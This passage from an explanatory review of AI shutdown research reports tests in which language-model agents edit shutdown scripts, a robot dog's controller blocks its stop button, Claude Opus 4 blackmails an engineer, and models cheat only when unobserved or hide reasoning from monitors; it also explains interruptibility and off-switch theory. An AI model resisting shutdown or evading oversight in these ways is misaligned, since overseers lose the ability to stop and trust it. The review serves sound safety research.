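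The signature check helps distinguish models that were confused about the request from models that were trying to finish the work. On Terminal-Bench, models described the request as suspicious in 38.6 per cent of non-compliant responses, but most of these responses came from Qwen, and few included the check that could have settled whether the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had learned that the signature was genuine, so it could not reasonably doubt who had sent the request.

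In about a quarter of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model wrote that the task came first. Some models also treated a stop request as a reason to hurry. After the warning about its token budget, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out". But in almost a fifth of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model accepted the shutdown and then chose the action that would postpone it, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may differ from what caused its behaviour. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

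When the request arrived also mattered. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a record to 6.1 per cent near the end, when its job was almost done. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it questioned fewer of the later requests. An operator can't assume that an agent that stops promptly in its first few minutes will also do so after several hours.

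These tests begin when the stop request arrives, so they miss an important possibility, that an agent acts earlier to prevent the request. An agent that had talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score. Advance notice gives an agent time to prepare. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports that, outside these tests, an internal OpenAI model read about its coming shutdown and considered arranging its own restart before dropping the idea. The goals in the tests also came from the users, and a model that had picked up an unwanted goal in training might resist more.

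### Models that suspect a test

A model may resist shutdown more or less often if it treats the situation as a test rather than as real. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle and that the real challenge was to finish the maths in spite of it. When the researchers told the model beforehand to comply, it failed to do so immediately in only 16 per cent of trials, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those failures. A model that treats the shutdown script as an obstacle in a game may interfere with it more than it would in a real shutdown.

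In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, since the model formed the belief itself and the runs may have differed in other ways. But it would be unwise to assume that a model that behaves well in an obvious test will behave as well elsewhere.

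Models' ability to recognise tests is a growing problem as they improve. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that the model recognised a test and made a significant choice because of that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how this changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the safety results make the model look safer or less safe than it is. Concordia AI also found that models often recognised its shutdown tests, and it advises caution about the results, so the 40 per cent figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro could be too high or too low.

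Tests based on real work appear harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. With the stop request included, the bug-fixing and command-line transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98, while those from real developers' sessions averaged 0.79. A separate set of transcripts from real use scored 0.81, so the judges rated genuine work about as likely to be a test. However, the judges were not the models being tested, and a stronger model might detect clues that they missed.

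### From a shutdown script to a power supply

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research repeated its experiment with a robot dog. A language model controlled the dog, using its camera to patrol a room that had a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". In 3 of 10 trials with the real robot, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the software that handled it. It did so in 52 of 100 simulated trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it.

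The model resisted in 3 out of 10 trials with a real robot. Assuming a constant underlying rate, that result is compatible with any rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, so ten trials are too few to show that the model behaved better with a real robot than in a virtual task. The demonstration does show that the behaviour can carry over from a virtual task to a moving machine.

The button, though, worked through software that the model could edit. If it had cut the current to the motors directly, as a category 0 emergency stop does, changing the software would not have kept the dog moving. In the maths test, the agent could also edit the shutdown script. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 run on their developers' servers, so the script could not have cut the power to the chips running them.

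Resisting a power cut would usually be much harder than editing a file. In the worked example of an agent deciding whether to disable its off-switch, it interfered only when the expected gain outweighed the drawbacks. Those drawbacks almost disappear when the agent only has to edit a file it can already change. To stop a person from opening a breaker that has no network connection, an agent would need a body, a human helper or a successful threat. A high rate of interference with scripts is therefore weak evidence that the same model could defeat a power cut, though it is a good reason to keep the off-switch where the agent can't edit it.

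The gap would narrow if people gave an agent control over breakers, generators or building software. The agent might then protect its power supply with the same sort of simple change that models made in these tests, and for the same reason, to finish the job. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a simulated data centre to manage, announcing a power cut partway through its work and recording whether it kept the backup power running against orders.

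Andon Labs has tested more directly whether the offer of electricity can sway models, using robots controlled by language models. According to 3DTested's *Stressed-out AI-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown*, its researchers got models whose robots were low on battery to break their own rules in exchange for a charger. The models may have been playing the part of a desperate robot. Even so, if an operator relies on a low battery to keep a robot under control, someone else might gain influence over it by offering to charge it.

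## Training software so that interruptions do not change what it learns

Reinforcement learning trains software to favour the actions that earn it the most reward, which can teach it to avoid interruptions. If people often stop it in one place, it earns less there, so it may learn to stay away from that place, disable the off-button or avoid whoever presses it. Researchers have worked out how to prevent this for some kinds of learning software.

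### A robot that learns to stay indoors

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. The second reward is higher because the owners care more about that job. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it inside. If a trip cut short by rain earns nothing, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot earns more by staying in and sorting.

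The owners chose sensible rewards and only wanted to keep the robot dry. From their point of view, the robot is wrong to treat their interventions as part of its job.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution starts with how the interruption happens. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. When someone presses the button, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff", and then returns to its own. In the agent's records, it looks as if the agent had chosen those actions itself. At each step, the probability of an action is

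θI × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its probability under the agent's own policy)

Here I is 1 if a valid stop signal has arrived and 0 if not, though it can also take values in between. θ is the probability that the agent obeys the signal.

An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the policy that would earn the most reward with no further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies from the same points in the agent's actual history. The gap in expected reward between them must shrink to zero over time, while θ rises to 1. They call an agent merely "interruptible" if it carries out interruptions, whatever it learns from them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls the learning problem part of corrigibility.

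### One interrupted step

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

| Algorithm | New value of Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q in s′] |
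| Sarsa | (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)] |

In both rules, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how fast the agent learns and γ discounts later rewards. The rules differ only in the last term, where Sarsa uses a′, the action the agent takes next, and Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the agent takes it.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the warehouse robot earns 1 for every step it spends carrying boxes outside and 0.6 for every step it spends sorting. If nobody interrupts it, the correct estimates are:

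| Situation | Action | Estimate | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Carry boxes | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 |
| Inside | Go outside | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 |
| Inside | Sort boxes | 8.7 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 9 |
| Outside | Go back in | 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 |

The robot goes outside, which earns nothing in itself. Then it starts to rain, the operator presses the button, and the interruption policy sends the robot back in. Each algorithm now updates its estimate for going outside:

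- Q-learning: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9
- Sarsa: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 8.1) = 8.145

A single interruption has not changed Q-learning's estimate for going out, but it has lowered Sarsa's below the 8.7 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot now prefers to stay indoors. A dry trip could raise Sarsa's estimate again. But if the operator interrupts half of all steps outside, Sarsa's estimates eventually settle at about 5.2 for going out and 6 for sorting, and the robot stays indoors.

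Sarsa's arithmetic is correct, and its estimates better forecast the reward the robot will get in a rainy country with a careful operator. Q-learning estimates the reward the robot could get if nobody intervened, so the robot keeps going out and the operator keeps bringing it back, as the owners wanted.

Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes Sarsa. Their version, Safe Sarsa, draws a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the interruption forced on it. In this example, a′ would normally be "carry boxes", and the estimate would stay at 9.

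### What the proof requires

The proof that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible has several conditions:

- There is a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any one to any other.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The learning rate shrinks, slowly enough that the agent can still correct its early mistakes and fast enough that the estimates settle.
- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, in spite of the interruptions, while increasingly choosing the action that looks best.

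To meet the last condition, Orseau and Armstrong have the agent ignore some presses of the button, especially early on. If the operator stopped the robot every time it reached the door, the robot would never learn what carrying boxes is worth. Under one of their schedules, the chance of ignoring a press could be 1/√n on the agent's nth visit to a situation, which is 10 per cent on the hundredth visit and 1 per cent on the ten-thousandth. Under another, which depends on the total number of steps, the chance could still be about 7 per cent after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the button could become reliable faster without losing the guarantee.

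An emergency stop that sometimes fails would be unacceptable. An operator could add a second switch that always works, but using it often might keep the agent from exploring enough for the proof to apply.

According to Clark, the guarantee also holds only for certain algorithms and only asymptotically, meaning that the effect of interruptions on the agent's choices eventually vanishes but may be large at any particular time. When several agents learn together, interruptions may change the joint policy they learn, a problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines.

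Orseau and Armstrong extend the result beyond warehouses by proving a weaker version for an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. No computer could run this agent, but the proof is still good evidence that great competence doesn't by itself make an agent resist, because what the agent learns to maximise also matters.

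People sometimes want an agent to take interruptions into account. If the owners switch the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down its box beforehand. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to put the box down. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test of whether learning agents leave an off-switch alone. The agent moves around a grid for at most 100 steps per episode. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal at the far end of a narrow corridor. One square in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the agent there until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption.

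If the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, the direct route earns 42 points half the time and about −100 the other half, an average of about −29. The detour earns 38 every time. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore take the detour and disable the switch, although the researchers wanted it to take the direct route and accept the interruptions.

They trained two more elaborate algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its own current behaviour, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

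The choice of algorithm offers no protection if the software records the wrong action. Rainbow's good result depended on the software recording "up" when the interruption replaced the agent's move "left" with "up". Otherwise, Rainbow would have learned that going left often fails. Likewise, if the warehouse software recorded the forced walk indoors as "carry boxes", Q-learning's estimate for carrying would drop from 10 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8.1, or 9.05.

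Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between the two agents to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa and A2C) or can learn about a different one (off-policy, like Q-learning). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that this explanation fails. They tested four algorithms on versions of the off-switch task and a second task, in which the agent passes a flask of whisky. Drinking the whisky earns a few points but makes most of the agent's later moves random, making its goal harder to reach.

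| Algorithm | On-policy? | Disabled the off-switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (same rule as Safe Sarsa) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa (ordinary Sarsa) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it did not interfere with the switch. Langlois and Everitt conclude that an agent's response to interruption depends on the objective its algorithm satisfies in the long run. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep those that earn the most reward, account for anything that affects total reward, including the operator. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa act as if their chosen actions are always carried out.

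The whisky results show a drawback of this approach. In this set-up, an agent that can't learn that people override its moves also can't learn that drinking whisky makes those moves more random. A designer can sometimes get both behaviours right, but must decide in advance which changes the software treats as interruptions and which as facts about the world.

In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent could do a job in simulation or in reality, and cheating earned more reward in both. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the real job if it cheated there. The Q-learning agent, which was blind to interruptions, cheated in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. An agent trained with evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in simulation and cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable,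 although it earns less reward, because its overseer can see that the rewards are wrong.

Another approach hides the interruption from the agent. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison show an ordinary learning agent going out of its way to disable its button. They modify the button so that pressing it moves the agent's learning into a simulation, where it continues as if nothing had happened, while a copy that cannot learn follows a fixed policy in the real world. This is easy on a grid, but a robot in a busy warehouse would need a very good simulation.

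### Paying the agent for being shut down

Changing the goal is a more direct way to make an agent indifferent to its off-switch. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI that planned to betray people would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if it valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful betrayal, those extra steps would only complicate its plan, and it would probably leave the detonator alone. People can use Armstrong's method without understanding what the AI wants, provided they can alter its utility function (the rule that assigns a value to each outcome).

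*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the idea in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, measures success at the agent's normal work, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down properly. If shutdown is worth too little, the agent has a reason to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is worth too much, a reason to get it pressed.

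To balance the two, the programmers add a correction to the value of shutdown, which depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses, given a] − E[U_S if somebody presses, given a]

E stands for expected value. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, the correction is 8, and the agent gets 10 either way. Once somebody presses the button, the correction is fixed, so the agent gets the most by shutting down properly.

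In the earlier example, the agent had a task worth 1 and a 30 per cent chance of being shut down. Disabling the button subtracted 0.05 from that value, and the agent disabled it. With the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1 and disabling it is worth 0.95, so the agent leaves it alone. The correction also works when the task is worth much more, whereas a fixed penalty for tampering fails. If the task were worth 1,000, leaving the button alone would be worth 1,000 and disabling it 999.95.

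### Why an indifferent agent lets the switch break

The correction cancels too much. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses its shutdown button. Suppose the extra effort counts as −0.01, and the disaster of machines still running after a shutdown counts as −1,000.

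| | Machines that halt | Machines that keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown, before the correction | 2 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 7.99 | 1,010 |
| Shutdown, after the correction | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machines that keep going because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that it would make the same choice no matter how small the saving or how bad the result of a shutdown.

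Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list related failures. An indifferent agent need not maintain equipment that it uses only during a shutdown, or make sure that it receives the right instructions. If the wire to its button came loose, it would have no reason to spend a second reattaching it. It might also copy itself to speed up its work, with no reason to give the copies working off-switches. Armstrong warned in 2010 that keeping an AI indifferent while it redesigns itself would take great care. According to Soares and colleagues, his later version of the method avoids the problem of neglected equipment, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

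Their own version also encourages odd gambles. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. When the button is pressed, the correction gives the agent the reward it would expect if nobody pressed it, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button means heads. So the agent values building the arm at 10, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

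Causal indifference, a refinement that Carey and Everitt credit to a 2016 proposal by Taylor, calculates values as if somebody had set the button from outside. The agent can then infer nothing about the coin from the arm, and both options are worth 5. A causally indifferent agent also has reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building machines that ignore shutdown. It still has no reason to keep people properly informed, so they might not realise that they should press the button.

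These methods concern what an agent learns and what it has reason to do, and they assume that the interruption reaches the agent. Orseau and Armstrong say that their probabilities describe what happens once someone has pressed the button. A machine with no motive to resist can still fail to obey, as the Galaxy 15 satellite did. Of the six premises in the case for cutting the power, safe interruptibility supports only the fourth, that the system does not prevent the cut.

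### How much of this applies to language models

Not much of the theory applies directly to language models. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. They mostly use policy-gradient methods, which make high-reward behaviour more likely and are closer to A2C than to Q-learning. Leike and colleagues list policy gradient among the methods that are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all such methods could easily be fixed. If being stopped during training reduces a model's reward, the model could learn to avoid being stopped.

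Discarding the interrupted runs may not help, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose a model edits its shutdown script in 100 training runs and leaves it alone in another 100, and the script then stops 50 of the runs in which it was left alone. If the developer discards those 50 and trains the model to imitate the rest, two-thirds of the examples will show it editing the script.

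After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so it learns nothing from being stopped unless the developer later trains it on a record of the interruption. The models that resisted in Palisade Research's maths test were reacting to a shutdown warning, not to repeated interruptions. Changing how a model learns from interruptions would not necessarily prevent that resistance.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that Orseau and Armstrong's approach works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and its shutdown signals. A language model can read about both. Hudson proposes a different construction, which begins, surprisingly, by giving the agent a free way to refuse shutdown. Since refusing costs nothing, the agent no longer gains by taking a detour to disable the button. The designer then scores each action by how well it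 would have served the original goal if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With made-up values for the grid test and a bonus of 0.1:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

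The best action is now the one people want. The agent must also care only about its immediate score, since otherwise it would protect its chance of scoring more later. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the method works for nearly any goal without loss of performance, and extends it to new agents that the agent creates. One weakness is that an agent might still block a shutdown if doing so did not lower its score. Another is that the designer has to give the agent an option to refuse, which would be dangerous if training then failed to instil the new goal.

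Hudson's grid agents behaved as intended. With language models, Hudson changed only the prompt, which sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This result is encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover it because a prompt doesn't give a model a precisely defined goal.

Developers can also reward models for accepting shutdown and penalise them for avoiding it. According to Clark, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this training could make corrigibility stable, with small errors tending to correct themselves. Clark says that no result yet settles whether he is right. For now, the evidence about language models comes from behavioural tests like those of Biyani and colleagues, which can find resistance to shutdown but can't prove that there is none.

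"Interruptible" has since acquired other meanings. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) examines how well models cope when their reasoning is cut short or the problem changes halfway through. It leaves training models to handle this better for future work. A model could do well on that test and still resist shutdown.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "interruptibility" to mean that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. It recommends that developers build those controls outside the agent's reasoning, with system-level privileges. OpenAI's Control Room roughly fits this description.

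## Designs that give an agent reason to accept shutdown

Under utility indifference, an agent gains nothing by avoiding shutdown, but it also has no reason to maintain its off-switch. Other designs try to make accepting shutdown part of what the agent wants.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* models a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot has thought of an action and has three choices:

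- Act at once, bypassing the person.
- Propose the action and wait. She then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- Switch itself off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Being off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the choices are worth:

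- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits for the human to decide because she knows something it doesn't. If she judges perfectly, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off, whatever it believes. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

People make mistakes, though. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

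0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4, the expected payoff from waiting falls to 2, the same as from acting at once. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better to bypass her. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting will wait only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

A robot therefore becomes harder to stop as it grows more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8, while waiting for a person who errs 2 per cent of the time is worth 9.7. The paper's own model of human error is milder, because people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake.

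A machine should sometimes ignore its off-switch. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch. But a robot that wrongly classed an adult engineer with the toddler would ignore her too. Too much uncertainty is also a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask, but is too inefficient to be useful.

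### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational.

Suppose a robot is about to install a software update. The robot can see whether there is a backup but has no way to tell the person, who can't see it. Only she can see whether the update has a serious bug. The four combinations of backup and bug are equally likely, and the table gives the value of installing the update in each.

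| | No bug | Bug |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 10 | 1 |
| No backup | 10 | −10 |

If the robot always asks before installing the update, the human refuses whenever she sees a bug, because installing is then worth −4.5 on average. Always asking is worth 5 on average, but they can get 5.25 if the robot installs the update without asking when there is a backup and asks only when there isn't. So under the best plan for both of them, the robot bypasses her half the time.

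The paper proves that a robot can always defer to a rational person who is fully informed, but never has to defer if it is fully informed itself. According to the paper, simple remedies, such as giving the person more information or the robot less, may backfire. This matters because the AI systems people most want to be able to stop may know a great deal that their overseers don't.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. First, the game relies on the principle that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off, but an agent might not value learning. Second, even an agent that values learning might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. For example, it might take a press of the button as a sign that the person is tired.

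Hudson raises the most basic objection, that the game assumes the robot already wants what is best for the person, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A robot that only wanted paperclips would learn nothing useful from the person's decision and would have the usual reason to disable the switch.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, asks how to keep an agent shutdownable even if training gives it the wrong goal. He proposes an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour alone, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

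People can have similar preferences. Somebody might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley's agent is more extreme because it never prefers a long run to a short one, however much the long run is improved.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown would not resist shutdown at random. In the real world, a competent agent never chooses that length outright, because people might switch it off early or late whatever it does. Its actions only change the odds, and an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to change them, just as a customer who likes every flavour equally won't pay for a better chance of getting one of them.

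In his main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it:

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping early | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent ignores the odds and compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length.

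The agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn its user either $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow if it is still running. The first option earns $1 whether or not the agent is shut down before tomorrow. The second earns nothing if it is shut down and $3 if it isn't. If the agent gives both cases equal weight, it chooses the second option, which averages $1.50 rather than $1. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. Such a person would still invest, but wouldn't spend money on trying to live longer.

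The argument assumes that an agent must give something up to resist shutdown. If the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the off-button, the agent will build there and block the button by accident. Thornley recommends several separate off-switches, so that an agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

Another weakness is that the agent may arrange in advance to stay on only if it gets good news. In one of Thornley's examples, building a helper robot to do this raises the average earnings of the long runs from $2.50 to about $3.33, although no single run earns more. The agent doesn't build the helper if it costs $1. Thornley also expects such an agent to use the easiest method, which will probably be visible, because hiding takes effort and only changes the odds of being caught.

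Hudson objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. After receiving the command, it might still plan for the one-in-a-million case in which the command fails. Designers can give less weight to unlikely run lengths, but the agent can't adjust those weights to reflect its own effect on the odds, because ignoring that effect keeps it from resisting shutdown.

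### Training an agent to be neutral

Developers can produce such an agent by reducing its reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, while preventing it from remembering which lengths it chose. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random. An earlier study tried this with simple agents in a single grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and a language model.

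Their agents collect coins in small grids before a time limit, and can press a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays a series of 32 identical rounds. The reward in round i is the fraction it collects of the coins available in a run of that length, multiplied by

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where a is how often it has already chosen that length in the series, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, another long run has a multiplier of 0.9², or 0.81, while a short run has one of 0.9⁻², or about 1.23.

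Cullen and colleagues then tested the agents on 200 new grids and tested the language model on written descriptions of grids, with five possible answers. Two of the agents used the standard learning algorithms PPO and A2C.

| What they trained | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Language model | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices between the lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same one scores 0. A steady split of about 79 to 21 would score roughly 0.75, and one of 62 to 38 would score 0.96. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. The PPO and A2C agents scored 11 and 18 per cent higher on usefulness, respectively, than agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random kept them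 from memorising the training grids.

These results are good evidence that developers can train the unusual preferences and that the preferences carry over to new grids, but much weaker evidence that the agents would accept shutdown. A perfectly neutral agent in these grids presses the delay button half the time. The claim that such an agent won't sacrifice anything to resist shutdown in the wider world comes from Thornley's theory, and the experiment didn't test it.

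### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores, in this order of importance:

1. Deference: it proposes its action and waits for a person's decision.
2. Access to the switch: it does not change whether the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells people is true.
4. Caution: it avoids closing off future options.
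5. Usefulness: it does its job.

The agent adds up the scores, weighted so that no gain in its job score can make up for bypassing people. This requires a cap on the job score. If that score ranges from −10 to 10, the agent can gain at most 20, so a penalty of more than 20 for disabling the switch always outweighs the gain. A task worth 1,000 could outweigh a smaller fixed penalty, but Nayebi's cap rules out such tasks.

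He bases his case for separate scores on an impossibility result about agents that maximise the total of a single reward over time. He considers environments where switching off yields zero reward forever, some disasters earn a positive reward by mistake, and the agent can permanently replace its reward with a constant more than twice the highest normal value.

Suppose the normal reward is at most 1 per step, and each later step counts for 0.9 of the one before. The agent can earn at most 10 without rewiring its reward. Rewiring it to give 2.1 per step brings the total close to 20, even counting the step spent on rewiring, and switching off gives the agent nothing. Any agent that maximises the total will therefore rewire its reward and stay on. Nayebi concludes that no single reward of this kind can meet all the standard conditions for corrigibility across these environments.

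The result is correct but narrower than it sounds, because it assumes the agent has an option that ruins every reward. It doesn't show that a single reward must fail when the agent can't tamper with it. Nayebi's five scores also add up to one number in the one-round version of his design, so the protection there comes from the choice of scores and their weights.

The design handles the missing information in the software-update example. The robot would wait for the person even if it could see a backup, because the design puts deference ahead of doing the job well. Nayebi proves this for a single round, and proves a weaker guarantee for agents that act repeatedly and create other agents. If the agent learns its scores with small errors, the chance of a safety failure stays below a limit that grows with those errors.

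The main difficulty is teaching a system the scores, including what counts as a true statement or a lost option, in situations that the training data may not cover. Nayebi acknowledges that this problem remains. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever break the rules, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

Obedience doesn't guarantee good results either. To guarantee them, Nayebi has to assume that people press the button whenever stopping would be better. But people probably won't read every request if an agent asks for approval thousands of times a day.

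### Agents that want to be off

One idea is to make shutdown the agent's main goal, but the agent may then do no work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early version as "suicidal" because the agent shuts down immediately if it can.

Conitzer proposes an AI whose first goal is to switch itself off and whose second is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and a simple off-button is between them. An AI with modest abilities can't reach the button, so it does useful work. One that becomes capable enough to be worrying breaks out of the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

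Designers have to make sure each dangerous ability opens the inner sandbox. If they worry about the AI gaining free internet access, they can set up a public website that shuts the AI down after a single visit. If they worry about manipulation, they can set puzzles that require an understanding of how people think and are easier to solve than the staff are to manipulate.

Unlike most safety measures, Conitzer's valve doesn't require people to notice a danger and act on it. The AI has a reason to trigger the valve, whereas it might try to evade an ordinary alarm. The valve can also supplement other safety measures.

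However, Conitzer lists many ways this design could fail. The AI might change the world to ensure it stays off, or build other AIs to help. Designers might overlook a dangerous ability. People might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system, until the AI is dangerous but can no longer reach the button. This last failure seems the most likely, because owners lose money when their product keeps switching itself off.

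An AI whose goal is to be shut off but that can't reach the button could frighten people into pressing it. Conitzer proposes making the button easier to reach than any dangerous alternative, but this depends on the designers judging all of the AI's abilities correctly.

### Hudson's transformation

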